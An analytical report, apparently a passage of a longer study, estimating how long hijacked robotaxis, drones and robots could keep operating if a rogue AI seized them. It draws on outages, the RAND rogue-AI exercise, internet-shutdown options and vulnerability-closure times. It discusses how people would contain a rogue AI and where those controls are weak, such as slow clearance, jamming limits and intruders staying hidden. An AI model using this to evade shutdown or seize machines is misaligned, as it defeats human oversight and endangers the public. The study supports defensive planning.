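Cars carry far more energy. Waymo told California's regulator that all its robotaxis, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai, are electric. The I-PACE's battery holds about 90 kilowatt-hours, nearly a thousand times as much as the Mavic's. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that 85 kilowatt-hours are usable, that driving at an average of 15 miles an hour takes 6 kilowatts, and that the computers, sensors and cooling take another 2. The gasoline car is assumed to have a 50-liter tank, and the table lists its fuel use instead of power.

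| Machine | Usable energy | Average use | Endurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone with a parcel | 500 Wh | 1,500 W | 20 minutes | Assumed |
| Consumer drone | 95 Wh | 112 W | 51 minutes | DJI, Gladstone HiFi |
| Walking robot, in normal use | 564 Wh | 376 W | 90 minutes | Boston Dynamics |
| Walking robot, motors off | 564 Wh | 188 W | 3 hours | Boston Dynamics |
| Electric robotaxi, driving | 85 kWh | 8 kW | About 11 hours | Assumed |
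| Gasoline car, driving in a city | 50 liters | 2.4 liters an hour | About 21 hours | Assumed |
| Electric robotaxi, standing with computers on | 85 kWh | 2 kW | About 43 hours | Assumed |
| Gasoline car, idling | 50 liters | 1 liter an hour | About 50 hours | Assumed |

The figures for cars are much rougher than those for the consumer drone and the walking robot. A standing robotaxi would last 21 hours if it drew 4 kilowatts rather than 2, and 85 hours if it drew 1. The driving figure roughly fits what Waymo's cars do in practice. At these rates, the 170 miles or so that each car covers in a day would take about 91 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than one full battery.

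So a robotaxi in service probably needs a full charge's worth of energy every day. Many cars will be well below full at any given time, and an intruder could use only the remaining charge. If charge levels were spread evenly between 20% and 100%, the average car could drive for about 6 hours, compared with 11 on a full charge.

### Who refills them

Someone has to plug in a consumer drone or swap its battery between flights. DJI lists charging times of 51 minutes with its fastest adapter and 80 minutes with a smaller one. The Mavic 4 Pro can also charge with the battery inside, but at no more than 65 watts, which takes almost an hour and a half at best. An owner with spare batteries can charge one while the drone flies on another, so the flight time hardly matters. An intruder would usually get only one flight without a helper to charge or swap the battery.

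A gasoline car takes minutes to refuel, but someone has to pump the gas and pay for it. Robotaxis return to depots, where staff normally plug them in. A hijacked robotaxi could perhaps drive itself to its own depot, but the staff there work for the company trying to recover it. Delivery drones also return to a base, where staff change the batteries or the drones recharge on a pad. Of the machines in the table, the walking robot can most clearly recharge without human help, if its owner has bought a dock.

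Recharging also means that only some of the machines can work at once. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs 60 minutes to recharge. The first drone takes off at the start, the second replaces it after 30 minutes and the third after 60. At 90 minutes the first is full again. The number of machines needed to keep one in the air is

(flight time + charging time) ÷ time on station = (30 + 60) ÷ 30 = 3

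and any fraction rounds up. If the drones had to fly five minutes each way to the place where they were wanted, each would spend only 20 minutes there, and the answer would be 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5, or five drones.

The United Nations training slides *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025) list a 45-minute flight time and a 70-minute charging time for that drone, which is common in professional work. Even with no travel time, the formula gives 2.6, so keeping one drone in the air continuously again takes three. A fleet of 300 could keep only about 115 in the air over a long period, though all 300 could fly at once for the first 45 minutes.

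### The cars that ran out of charge on July 4, 2026

More than 100,000 people went to the northern end of San Francisco on July 4, 2026, to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Afterwards, traffic jammed in the Presidio, the large park beside the bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars were stranded there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody has reported that the cars were hacked.

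More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the July 4 show and blocked it for hours. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a long line of others blocked Edie Road, an important connecting road in the park. Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove away once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. The company declined to give numbers. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) cites a local television report that several cars ran out of charge.

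Dave Guingona, who was stuck behind them, idled for nearly two hours before crews hauled the dead cars away, according to the trade newsletter EVwire. He said people got out of their cars and yelled at the Waymos because there were no drivers.

It is hard to say how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. In a letter described in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the mayor wrote that they stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping the city's shuttle buses. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo. Uber's data show that at 9 p.m. two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, but not who caused the slow traffic. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the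 city's Board of Supervisors, wants state regulators to consider keeping Waymo cars off the streets during major events, and even he called them one part of a "stew of bad things".

Barmann mentions readers who insisted that electric cars don't run out of charge easily in traffic. They are partly right. A car drawing 2 kilowatts while standing for two hours uses 4 kilowatt-hours, less than 5% of the battery. Even 5 hours at 4 kilowatts would use less than a quarter. So the cars that died were probably low on charge when they entered the jam, unless they drew far more power than this. They would normally have gone to charge, but the traffic kept them from leaving. Hijacked cars that blocked the roads around them could strand themselves in the same way.

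Cars also use energy while they wait for help. Many people in the area lost cell phone service that night, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a robotaxi without communications can't get help. He also said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time. It isn't known whether either problem delayed the cars that ran out of charge.

Once a car's battery is empty, an intruder can no longer drive it or use its cameras. But the car is still in the road, and it may stay there longer than one with charge left, which could drive away when the jam clears or its operator regains control.

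Smaller machines are much less of an obstruction once their batteries run out. A drone has to land, and Spot weighs 34 kilograms, so two people can carry it to the side of the road.

### Dirt, weather and losses

Most parts wear too slowly to matter in a hijacking. At 170 miles a day, tires that are good for 30,000 miles last almost six months. Sensors need cleaning sooner. A robotaxi can wipe or spray some of its cameras and lidars, but the cleaning fluid runs out, and mud or wet snow can cover a lens within minutes. If the car's own software is still driving, it should stop the car when the sensors are too obscured. An intruder who overrode that software could keep the car moving, but it would be more likely to crash.

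Herger counted about a sixth of the San Francisco region's Waymo cars in one depot, which suggests how much of a working fleet may be off the road at once. The count doesn't show how much upkeep the cars need, because some were probably charging or waiting for the evening.

Weather limits drones more than cars. The United Nations slides list a wind limit of 12 meters per second (27 miles an hour) for the Mavic 3 Enterprise and a top speed of 15 meters per second in normal mode. Flying home against the strongest wind it can handle, the drone would cover only 3 meters of ground per second, so it could use most of its battery returning from a place it had reached in a few minutes. DJI specifies a charging temperature of 5 to 40 degrees Celsius for the Mavic 4 Pro's battery, so in freezing weather somebody has to bring it indoors to charge.

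Accidents can also disable a car. Gazetteer SF reports that on the same July 4, an empty Waymo drove into a lit firework and caught fire, and the fire department and other city authorities had to remove it. Another Waymo drove over a firework with passengers aboard and was undamaged.

Losses add up quickly when each machine makes many trips. If a fraction p of the drones is lost on every flight, the share left after n flights is

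share left = (1 − p)^n

A fleet that loses 1% of its drones on each flight shrinks by half after 69 flights. Drones that fly for 30 minutes and charge for 60 make 16 flights a day, so this would take a little over four days. At 5% per flight, it would take less than a day. These rates are only illustrations. The true rate depends on the drone, the weather, how crowded the sky is and whether anyone is trying to bring the drones down, and it can be far higher in a war.

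The December blackout gives a rough estimate of how quickly a robotaxi fleet would lose cars. Over 11 hours, crews had to retrieve about 8% of the cars that operated in the affected area, according to SFCTA's count. If a fleet kept losing cars at that rate and nobody returned them to service, half would be gone in about four days. That rate is too high for ordinary traffic, because the blackout was an unusually bad day, and it also includes some cars that had nothing wrong with them. But a hijacked fleet would be unlikely to drive in ordinary traffic. An intruder could also replace lost machines by hijacking more, as long as it still had access.

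### Charging without human hands

The need for people is shrinking, and Spot can already recharge itself. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Dock* (2020) describes a charging station with a printed marker that the robot uses to find the right dock, settle onto it and charge. The brochure gives a charging time of 2 to 3.5 hours, but the company's specifications now give about 50 minutes for an 80% charge.

That improvement halves the number of robots needed to keep one walking at all times. With 90 minutes of walking and 3.5 hours of charging, it takes four. A 50-minute charge to 80% should last about 72 minutes, and (72 + 50) ÷ 72 is 1.7, so two robots are now enough. They could rotate without anyone touching them for as long as both kept working and the docks had power.

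Drone docks work on the same principle. Some American police departments launch drones from docks to look at the scene of an emergency call, and industrial sites use docked drones for inspections. The rotation formula is a better guide to how long these drones could operate than the length of a single flight, which is about 51 minutes.

In some places, electric cars can also restore their charge without human help. The Chinese carmaker Nio runs thousands of stations that swap a car's battery in a few minutes, though only for cars built to fit them. Other companies are developing robot arms that insert a charging plug, and pads that charge a parked car without a cable. In San Francisco in July 2026, however, Waymo still relied on roadside crews and tow trucks for cars that had run out of charge.

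A robot with hands could in principle charge, refuel and repair hijacked machines using the same plugs, nozzles and tools that people use. This is the most serious long-term objection to the idea that such machines must soon run down. But few of these robots are in use yet, and to keep a fleet going they would have to be where the cars are, find spare parts, repair damage that nobody had planned for, and recharge themselves every few hours. People could also interrupt them at any of these steps. Plugging in a car is much easier than running a depot, so automatic charging will probably spread long before automatic repair.

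Docks also tie a machine to one place. Spot walks at up to 1.6 meters per second, so on an 80% charge it could go about 3.5 kilometers (2 miles) from its dock and still get back. The dock has to be sheltered, fixed in position and connected to mains electricity. It stands on the owner's property, and the owner can unplug it. A fully charged robot would then have about 90 minutes of normal use left, or three hours standing still with its motors off.

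## How people stop and remove the machines

People might stop hijacked machines before their batteries run out. Bystanders could act within seconds and police within an hour or so. Governments might take days or weeks, but they have much wider powers. No AI has hijacked a fleet, so the evidence comes from outages, protests and a war.

### Bystanders and drivers

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed robotaxis began putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods. A car with a cone on it stopped and didn't move until someone took the cone off. Placing the cone took one person a few seconds and did no damage. But it worked only because the car's software reacted to the cone by stopping, so it might not stop a car whose software an intruder controlled.

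Crowds have also destroyed robotaxis. In February 2024, people in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and threw a firework inside, and the car burned out. During protests against immigration raids in June 2025, people burned at least five Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles, and police warned that the batteries were giving off toxic gas. An intruder can't use a burned car, but it stays in the road until a tow truck comes. People could get close to these cars because the cars stopped for them, and a car that was ramming people would be far more dangerous to approach.

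Bystanders have more trouble moving a car that has already stopped. A robotaxi weighs about two tonnes, its wheels may be locked, and nobody on the street can unlock its controls. On July 4, 2026, drivers stuck behind Waymo's stopped cars had to wait for crews to haul the cars away.

### Police and tow crews

A tow truck can remove a car no matter who controls its software, but someone has to report the car first, and the truck has to get through the traffic behind the car.

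In Wuhan, stranded passengers had to call for help from the company whose system had just failed. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, and the system hung up each time, according to 凤凰网科技. He called the customer hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the company's rescue crew was slow to arrive. 凤凰网科技 reported in July that traffic police eventually freed a passenger who had spent almost two hours on an elevated road. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI systems, records that both police and company staff came to the stranded passengers.

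Those two hours are the time it took to rescue people. Clearing the last car from the road probably took longer, but nobody has published when that happened. The San Francisco blackout doesn't provide a clearance time either, because Waymo never disclosed how long its cars stood still.

### Operators that suspend their fleets

An operator can act on all its cars at once and needs nobody's permission. Within about a day of the fires in Los Angeles, Waymo removed its cars from downtown and stopped serving the area. It also cut back service before larger protests the following weekend. During the San Francisco blackout, the company suspended service less than an hour after requests for remote assistance surged. The day after the Wuhan outage, Baidu's customer service confirmed that all the company's robotaxis in the city had stopped taking orders, FintecDaily reports.

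A company mainly loses fares during such a suspension, and a false alarm would do much less harm than a ramming, so the company has little reason to delay once it sees a serious danger to its cars or the public.

These suspensions worked because the cars still obeyed their operator, except in Wuhan, where many had already stopped. In a hijacking, an order to return to the depot might never reach the cars. Staff could still keep cars that were already in a depot from leaving, for example by blocking the exit with a truck. Based on the mileage estimate for Waymo's California fleet, about half the cars are off the road on average. Not all of those are in depots, but staff could probably keep a large part of the fleet off the road without using a computer. To stop the rest, the company would need to end the intruder's remote access or send people to collect the cars.

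### Cutting mobile networks

Governments can go further and cut the connection that an intruder might be using. Russia does this more than any other country. Its authorities say they restrict mobile internet because Ukrainian drones use cellular networks to navigate. Those drones are military weapons, not hijacked machines, but the shutdowns show how disruptive this response can be.

Russia has had about 2,000 internet shutdowns a month since mid-2025, according to the monitoring project Na Svyazi, which relies largely on user reports (cited in Russian Election Monitor, *Internet Down, Voting On*, 2026). That is about 67 a day, which roughly fits the 59 regions that reported restrictions on September 21, 2026 (Antoniuk, *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, 2026).

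Russian authorities can evidently cut mobile service quickly and often, but they don't target the shutdowns well. Journalists found that only around 40% of initial shutdowns coincided with a drone attack, and some took place in Siberia and the Russian Far East, far from the front. Russian Election Monitor points out that officials may cut service early because they expect an attack, so the other shutdowns are not necessarily pretexts for censorship.

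During a mobile internet shutdown, card payments fail, taxi apps stop working, and deliveries and navigation become unreliable. In a March 2026 poll, 77% of Russians reported trouble with mobile internet in the past month. CNews, in *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026), reports that mobile traffic fell by as much as 40% in some regions in the first half of the year. State companies have gone back to landline phones, according to Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026).

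The most serious harm is that people don't hear about danger. When drones attacked a factory in Izhevsk in 2025, no siren sounded and residents couldn't read the warnings on the messaging app Telegram. Three people died and 35 were injured. Na Svyazi argues that a timely warning could have saved them and that the restrictions did not push the drones off course. Russia keeps a list of approved services that are supposed to work during shutdowns, including the emergency ministry's app. But the cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Antoniuk that even this app's alerts may fail, because they depend on Google systems that are not on the list.

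It is hard to tell how much the shutdowns protect Russia. Darbinyan thinks they prevent some attacks, but he notes that the number of attacks has risen anyway. The rise is weak evidence that the shutdowns are ineffective, since Ukraine may have launched more drones. He argues more convincingly that drones can also use satellite navigation and radio.

Shutting down the mobile network would cut off an intruder who reached the machines through it, but it would not stop a robot vacuum on a home's fixed connection or a machine whose onboard software was already carrying out the intruder's instructions. Robotaxis would also lose contact with their operators, and many might make a minimal-risk stop in the road. Their passengers would have trouble calling anyone.

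### Restricting airspace and bringing drones down

Authorities can close airspace to drones without interfering with any network. For the 2026 World Cup, the FAA banned unauthorized drones around matches and some fan events, with penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation or criminal charges, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. Such a ban deters owners who fly carelessly, but a fine would not deter an AI. The ban might still help police, because with fewer lawful drones flying, any drone they see is more likely to be a threat.

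Until recently, only federal agencies in the United States had explicit legal authority to shoot down drones or disrupt them electronically, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. Local police who saw a dangerous drone could look for its pilot, but a hijacked drone may have no pilot nearby.

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on December 18, 2025. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* explains that state and local police can gain the power under this law to track, seize, disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. They can use methods such as jamming, which drowns out a drone's radio signals. Officers must first be trained and certified, and may use only authorized equipment, according to the FCC, the federal communications regulator. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer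 Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense* puts federal funding for this work at $500 million over 2026 and 2027.

The detailed rules took more than six months. They were published on July 6, in the fourth week of the World Cup, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). The law on jamming is still in dispute. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that one of the decisions conflicts with a court ruling on the federal ban on interfering with communications.

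A trained team already on the spot could probably stop a single drone before its battery ran out. Most places have no such team, and a consumer drone flies for less than an hour, so the drone would often land by itself before anyone arrived. Police powers matter more for drones that take turns flying from charging docks, though police could also stop those by finding and unplugging the dock.

Jamming also has limits. A drone that loses its signal may hover, land or fly home, depending on its programming, and one flying on its own software may not need a control signal. Shooting a drone down endangers people below, which is why the police at Gatwick advised against it.

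### Regulators that keep a fleet off the road

Regulators act more slowly than operators, but they can keep machines out of use long after an incident. The Wuhan outage led to the longest known grounding of a large robotaxi fleet after a mass stoppage.

On April 2, two days after the outage, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish the results. On July 9, most of the cars were still parked under covers in out-of-the-way lots, according to 凤凰网科技. By August 3, people could order rides again in three outlying districts. The grounding had lasted about four months and ended only in part. FintecDaily reports that riders in one district completed trips, while orders in another long went unanswered. The cars avoided the busy city center.

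Without a published cause, it is unclear how much of the delay was the regulators' decision and how much was the company's.

Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and at their peak they averaged up to 20 trips a day each. At that rate, 1,000 cars would have made about 2.5 million trips in 124 days. The true loss was probably smaller because few days would have matched the peak, but the city evidently accepted the loss of many trips to keep the cars off its roads.

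China's national authorities also paused new permits for self-driving pilots across the country, and Chinese robotaxi companies' shares fell, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the freeze lasted nearly three months. Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, announced on July 21 that it had received one of the first new permits, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). These dates suggest that the freeze began in late April, about three weeks after the outage.

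Momenta's permit allowed only road tests in Shenzhen, and other cities had to do their own safety reviews before approving more. By late October, the carmaker Xpeng was licensed to carry paying passengers in its driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

A freeze on permits leaves existing cars on the road, so it would not help during a hijacking, but it limits how many machines an intruder could reach the next time. A regulator can ground cars only where it has authority. While its Wuhan cars were parked, Baidu began road tests with partners in Switzerland and London. If an AI hijacked the same model of car in many countries, each government would have to decide for itself whether to ground it.

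Regulators grounded the fleet and froze permits even though nobody had died and there was no proof that the cars were hacked. They would probably act faster and more harshly after a hijacking that killed people.

### Doubts about a wide shutdown

Most of these examples involve one company or one city. An attack on many kinds of machines across a country would be much harder to stop. RAND has asked people with government experience how they would respond to such an attack.

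*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. Each run lasted about two hours, and the players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

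In the first part, a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks were reported around the world. In the second part, a week later, the players learned that the attack was the work of AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

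In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they expected the government to need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. They would have preferred to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they had no plan for that either. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an intruder might disable a software-only switch. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

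Two groups of players also discussed what ordinary people should do, but reached no agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery. The fires in Los Angeles suggest that some people would not wait for official advice.

The exercise is good evidence that experienced people see no ready plan for a wide shutdown, but much weaker evidence about how long a real response would take. The 26 deaths and the AI's reach were scripted, and the players had two hours and no staff to check what was possible. The doubts also concerned water and power systems, which a government can't switch off without hurting the people who depend on them. Parking a few thousand robotaxis is much easier, and Waymo has decided to do it for a whole city in under an hour.

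### Shutting down the internet

A government might consider cutting off the AI everywhere at once by shutting down the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written by one of the exercise's designers, examines this option for an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It considers three methods: disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, disrupting the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

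The directory might be the easiest of these for the United States to shut down, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But other computers keep copies, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory at all. Physically disconnecting today's internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it infeasible.

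Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached, and coordinate that work without the internet while hospitals, banks and traffic control were also struggling. A shutdown would be an especially bad option against hijacked vehicles. It might cut the AI off from its fleet, but it could also leave many self-driving cars stopped in the road, including cars that no one had hijacked, and make it harder to send crews to them. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, though he thinks these are probably critical to any overall strategy. They would also work better against a hijacked fleet, because a city or company can use them without disconnecting everyone else.

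### What lengthens clearance time

Clearance time is how long it takes people to remove a stopped machine. For a group of cars, a rough estimate is

total clearance time = number of cars × time per car ÷ number of crews

If 20 crews each need 45 minutes per car, they can remove 100 cars in 3 hours and 45 minutes. They would need almost four days for 2,500 cars. The number of crews and the time per car are assumptions, since neither Waymo nor Baidu has published real figures.

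Removing each car takes longer when communications fail. Crews who can't receive calls have to search for stopped cars, and they can't ask the operator how to release the brakes. If each car took 75 minutes, 20 crews would need 6 hours and 15 minutes to remove 100 cars. Working phones may not help much if too many people call at once, as San Francisco's dispatchers found when they waited on hold with Waymo.

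An attack on many places at once would leave each city with fewer crews. Cities normally borrow tow trucks and police from their neighbors in an emergency, but the neighbors would keep them if they had stopped cars of their own. With only 10 crews and 75 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take 12 and a half hours. This is more than triple the original time, because there are fewer crews and each car takes longer to clear.

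The formula somewhat overstates how bad the result would be. Crews can start with the cars that block hospitals and fire stations, which would end much of the harm well before they reached the last car. Police might also push cars aside without waiting for a tow truck.

Uncertainty about the attacker delays some decisions more than others. In the RAND exercise, players who thought China might be responsible wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help locking down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as incompatible, so the government might lose time before choosing one. But the players also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

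Before towing a hijacked car, a crew needs to know whether it might start moving again or contains something dangerous, but not who hijacked it. Crews might wait for police to check each car, especially after the first deaths. A single explosive drone closed Leipzig/Halle airport for about two hours. A city with 100 suspicious cars would not have a bomb-disposal robot for each one.

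## How long remote access lasts before it is cut off

Defenders could end an intruder's control of every hijacked car at once by cutting off its access, but tow crews would still have to remove the stopped cars one at a time. There is no typical time for cutting off access. Some companies have closed a way into their machines within a day of learning about it, and others have taken more than a year. In most known cases, researchers found and reported the flaw, so the evidence shows how companies respond to warnings rather than to hijackings by an AI.

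### Four ways to end access

The operator can shut down the server that passes commands to its machines. This may take only minutes and works even if nobody knows how the intruder got in. However, the operator's own staff also lose contact with the machines.

The operator can cancel the stolen passwords or digital keys an intruder is using about as quickly, and the service keeps running. But the operator has to know which ones to cancel, and an intruder who has others can carry on.

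A mobile carrier can cut the machines' connection from outside. This helps if the intruder controls the operator's server, but not if the machines have another connection, such as a home's Wi-Fi.

Of these measures, repairing the flaw usually takes longest, because engineers have to find it, write and test a fix, and install the fix on the machines. It is also the only one that makes the machines safe to reconnect, though they stay safe only until someone finds another flaw.

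The length of the window is therefore a sum:

cyber window = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect

A company can cut off a hijacker by shutting down its server, even before it understands the break-in. Suppose it notices the hijacking after 10 minutes, takes 30 minutes to decide on a shutdown and needs 5 more to carry it out. The hijacker then has access for 45 minutes. If the company instead keeps the server running while engineers spend two days finding the flaw and one day fixing it, the hijacker has access for more than three days. These times are hypothetical, but Waymo did suspend its San Francisco service in under an hour during the blackout.

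### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee while the reporter Andy Greenberg was driving it on the road, with his consent. They worked from a basement miles away. According to PBS, they could control the steering, disable the transmission and, in some circumstances, disable the brakes.

Greenberg's article appeared on July 21. FCA US (2015), the American arm of the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, says in its chronology that the carrier tested a block in one market the next day and applied it nationwide on July 23. The block required no action from owners, and the company told NHTSA that it ended the long-range risk immediately.

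But by the company's own account, an outside security test had identified a potential flaw in January 2014, about 18 months before the block. Nearly all the delay therefore came before the company decided to act.

Repairing the cars took far longer than blocking the connection. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and offered owners a USB drive with new software, which they or a dealer could install. The table shows the company's figures from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

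| Date of company's report | Vehicles counted as remedied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

Almost all of the recalled cars eventually got the fix, although PBS had warned that many might remain vulnerable because the recall was voluntary. About 879,000 were still unfixed at the first report and about 19,000 at the last. Some of those 19,000 had been scrapped, stolen or exported.

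The Jeep recall probably went better than most, since it was widely publicized and many owners could do the repair at home. NHTSA compares recalls by their completion rates in the fifth quarter after a fix becomes available, and the Jeep recall had reached 96% by its fifth report. In many recalls, a sizable share of owners never bring the car in. If the carrier had not been able to block the connection, an intruder could have kept access to hundreds of thousands of Jeeps for months.

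No criminal is known to have used the flaw. *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, which reproduces NHTSA's closing summary, reports 30 complaints from people who suspected hacking. All but four came after the article, most concerned things like the radio or air conditioning, and investigators confirmed none as a hack. The case shows how fast a carrier can act once it has a description of the flaw, but not how long a company would take to notice a secret intruder.

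### Flaws closed at the company's server

Many newer cars receive commands through the maker's server, so the maker can close some flaws without changing the cars. The time before access is cut off has still varied widely. The table includes three cases that were outside the car industry or gave no control of movement, because few delays are known.

| Case | What was exposed | Time from warning to closure | Source |
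|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2024 | Data from about 800,000 cars | Hours | CyberInsider |
| Subaru, 2024 | Connected cars in three countries | Within 24 hours | ThaiCERT |
| DJI, 2026 | About 7,000 robot vacuums | About two weeks | DJI |
| Kia, 2024 | Millions of cars | About two months | SoS-VO |
| Unitree, 2023 to 2025 | At least 1,919 robot dogs | More than a year | heise online |

The Kia flaw is the most worrying of the car cases. *Hacking Kia* reports that Curry's team found it on June 11, 2024, and that it gave remote control over key functions of any Kia with the right hardware, even without an active subscription. SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* reports that Kia received the warning in June and had a fix in place in mid-August. As with the Subaru flaw that Curry helped find a few months later, these functions are mostly things an owner can do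 from a phone, and they fall far short of driving the car.

These delays could be longer or shorter than those in a real hijacking. A company that gets a report from researchers and sees no harm has little reason to switch off a service its customers use, and it would probably act much faster if its cars were hitting people. But the researchers told each company where the flaw was. In a hijacking, the company's engineers would have to find the flaw themselves, possibly while the intruder was changing the records they relied on.

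### Updates sent over the air

An over-the-air update avoids the trip to the dealer. The company writes and tests the new software, adds a digital signature that proves where it came from, and puts it on a server. Each machine downloads it, checks the signature and installs it, usually while parked or idle. DJI fixed its vacuums this way.

Not every machine gets an update on the first day. If 60% of the cars that still need it install it each day, 40% are still unpatched after one day, about 6% after three and about 1% after five. In practice, the last cars will probably take longer, because the same cars tend to stay parked for weeks. A car that is offline can't receive the fix, but an intruder can't reach it through the same connection either. When it reconnects, the intruder may reach it before the fix does.

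Companies also often send an update to a small group of cars first and check for problems, since a mistake in an update sent to every car at once could disable them all. This leaves the other cars vulnerable for longer. If defenders have cut the machines' connection, they would have to restore it under some kind of protection or install the repair by hand.

Robotaxis are easier to repair than private cars because one company owns the whole fleet. The company doesn't need permission from individual owners, and its staff can update the cars at the depot if the network is unsafe.

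### One break-in and one decision

Central control of a fleet helps both intruders and defenders. At Subaru, one flaw exposed the whole connected fleet until a single fix ended that access everywhere. If each car had needed its own break-in, an intruder would have reached far fewer of them, but the repair might have had to be made car by car, as with the Jeeps.

Suppose an intruder has broken into every machine in a country, and each operator has a 90% chance of cutting off access within a day. If one operator centrally controls all the machines, the intruder has a 90% chance of losing them all within a day and a 10% chance of keeping them all. If 20 operators each control a twentieth of the machines and succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. The intruder therefore probably keeps some machines after a day, but keeping all of them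 is practically impossible because every operator would have to fail.

On average, the intruder keeps 10% of the machines in both cases. Compared with separate networks, central control makes it more likely that the intruder keeps either all the machines or none, and less likely that they keep only some. Separate networks are therefore safer for a society that can tolerate some hijacked machines but not all of them. Vivek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about traffic. The benefit shrinks if the 20 operators use the same supplier's software, because then they are likely to fail together.

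### Why a fast, large and precise attack is difficult

To use a hijacked fleet, an intruder would have to gain control of many machines and direct them usefully before anyone cut off its access. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations seldom achieve all of this, because improving any one of speed, intensity of effects, and control over those effects tends to weaken the other two.

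Maschmeyer reasons that an intruder has to stay hidden at least until the operation takes effect, because it works through systems that belong to the victim. A victim who discovers the operation can respond fairly simply, he writes on the website Lawfare, by canceling credentials, repairing flaws and removing the malicious software. An intruder who hurries learns less about the system and is more likely to make mistakes, while taking longer may bring more control but gives the victim more time to notice. Larger effects usually require access to more systems, and something can go wrong in each one.

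Hijacking many machines at once would probably be harder to hide than hijacking one. If each hijacked car had an independent 1% chance per hour of alerting its operator, the chance of discovery in the first hour would be 1% with one car, 63% with 100 cars and 95% with 300. An intruder could avoid this by keeping the cars behaving normally until it needed them, but it would gain no force from them in the meantime.

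Robotaxi fleets weaken part of the trade-off, because the cars are so alike that knowledge gained from one probably applies to the rest. The intruder might get a larger effect without losing much control. But once the cars started blocking roads or ramming people, the intrusion would no longer be secret. Maschmeyer's argument would then be much stronger, because the attack would depend on systems that the victim knows it must shut down.

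The argument rests on narrow evidence. Maschmeyer's main case is the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and his shorter version of the argument, Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, refers to five major disruptive operations. Healey (2022) objects that the theory leaves out several important factors and so underestimates what cyber operations can do. Maschmeyer (2022) accepts that cyber operations can be used in many situations but holds that they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more urgent and important. If he is right, an AI that needed a fleet during a crisis would be at a disadvantage, though perhaps not one that could choose when to act.

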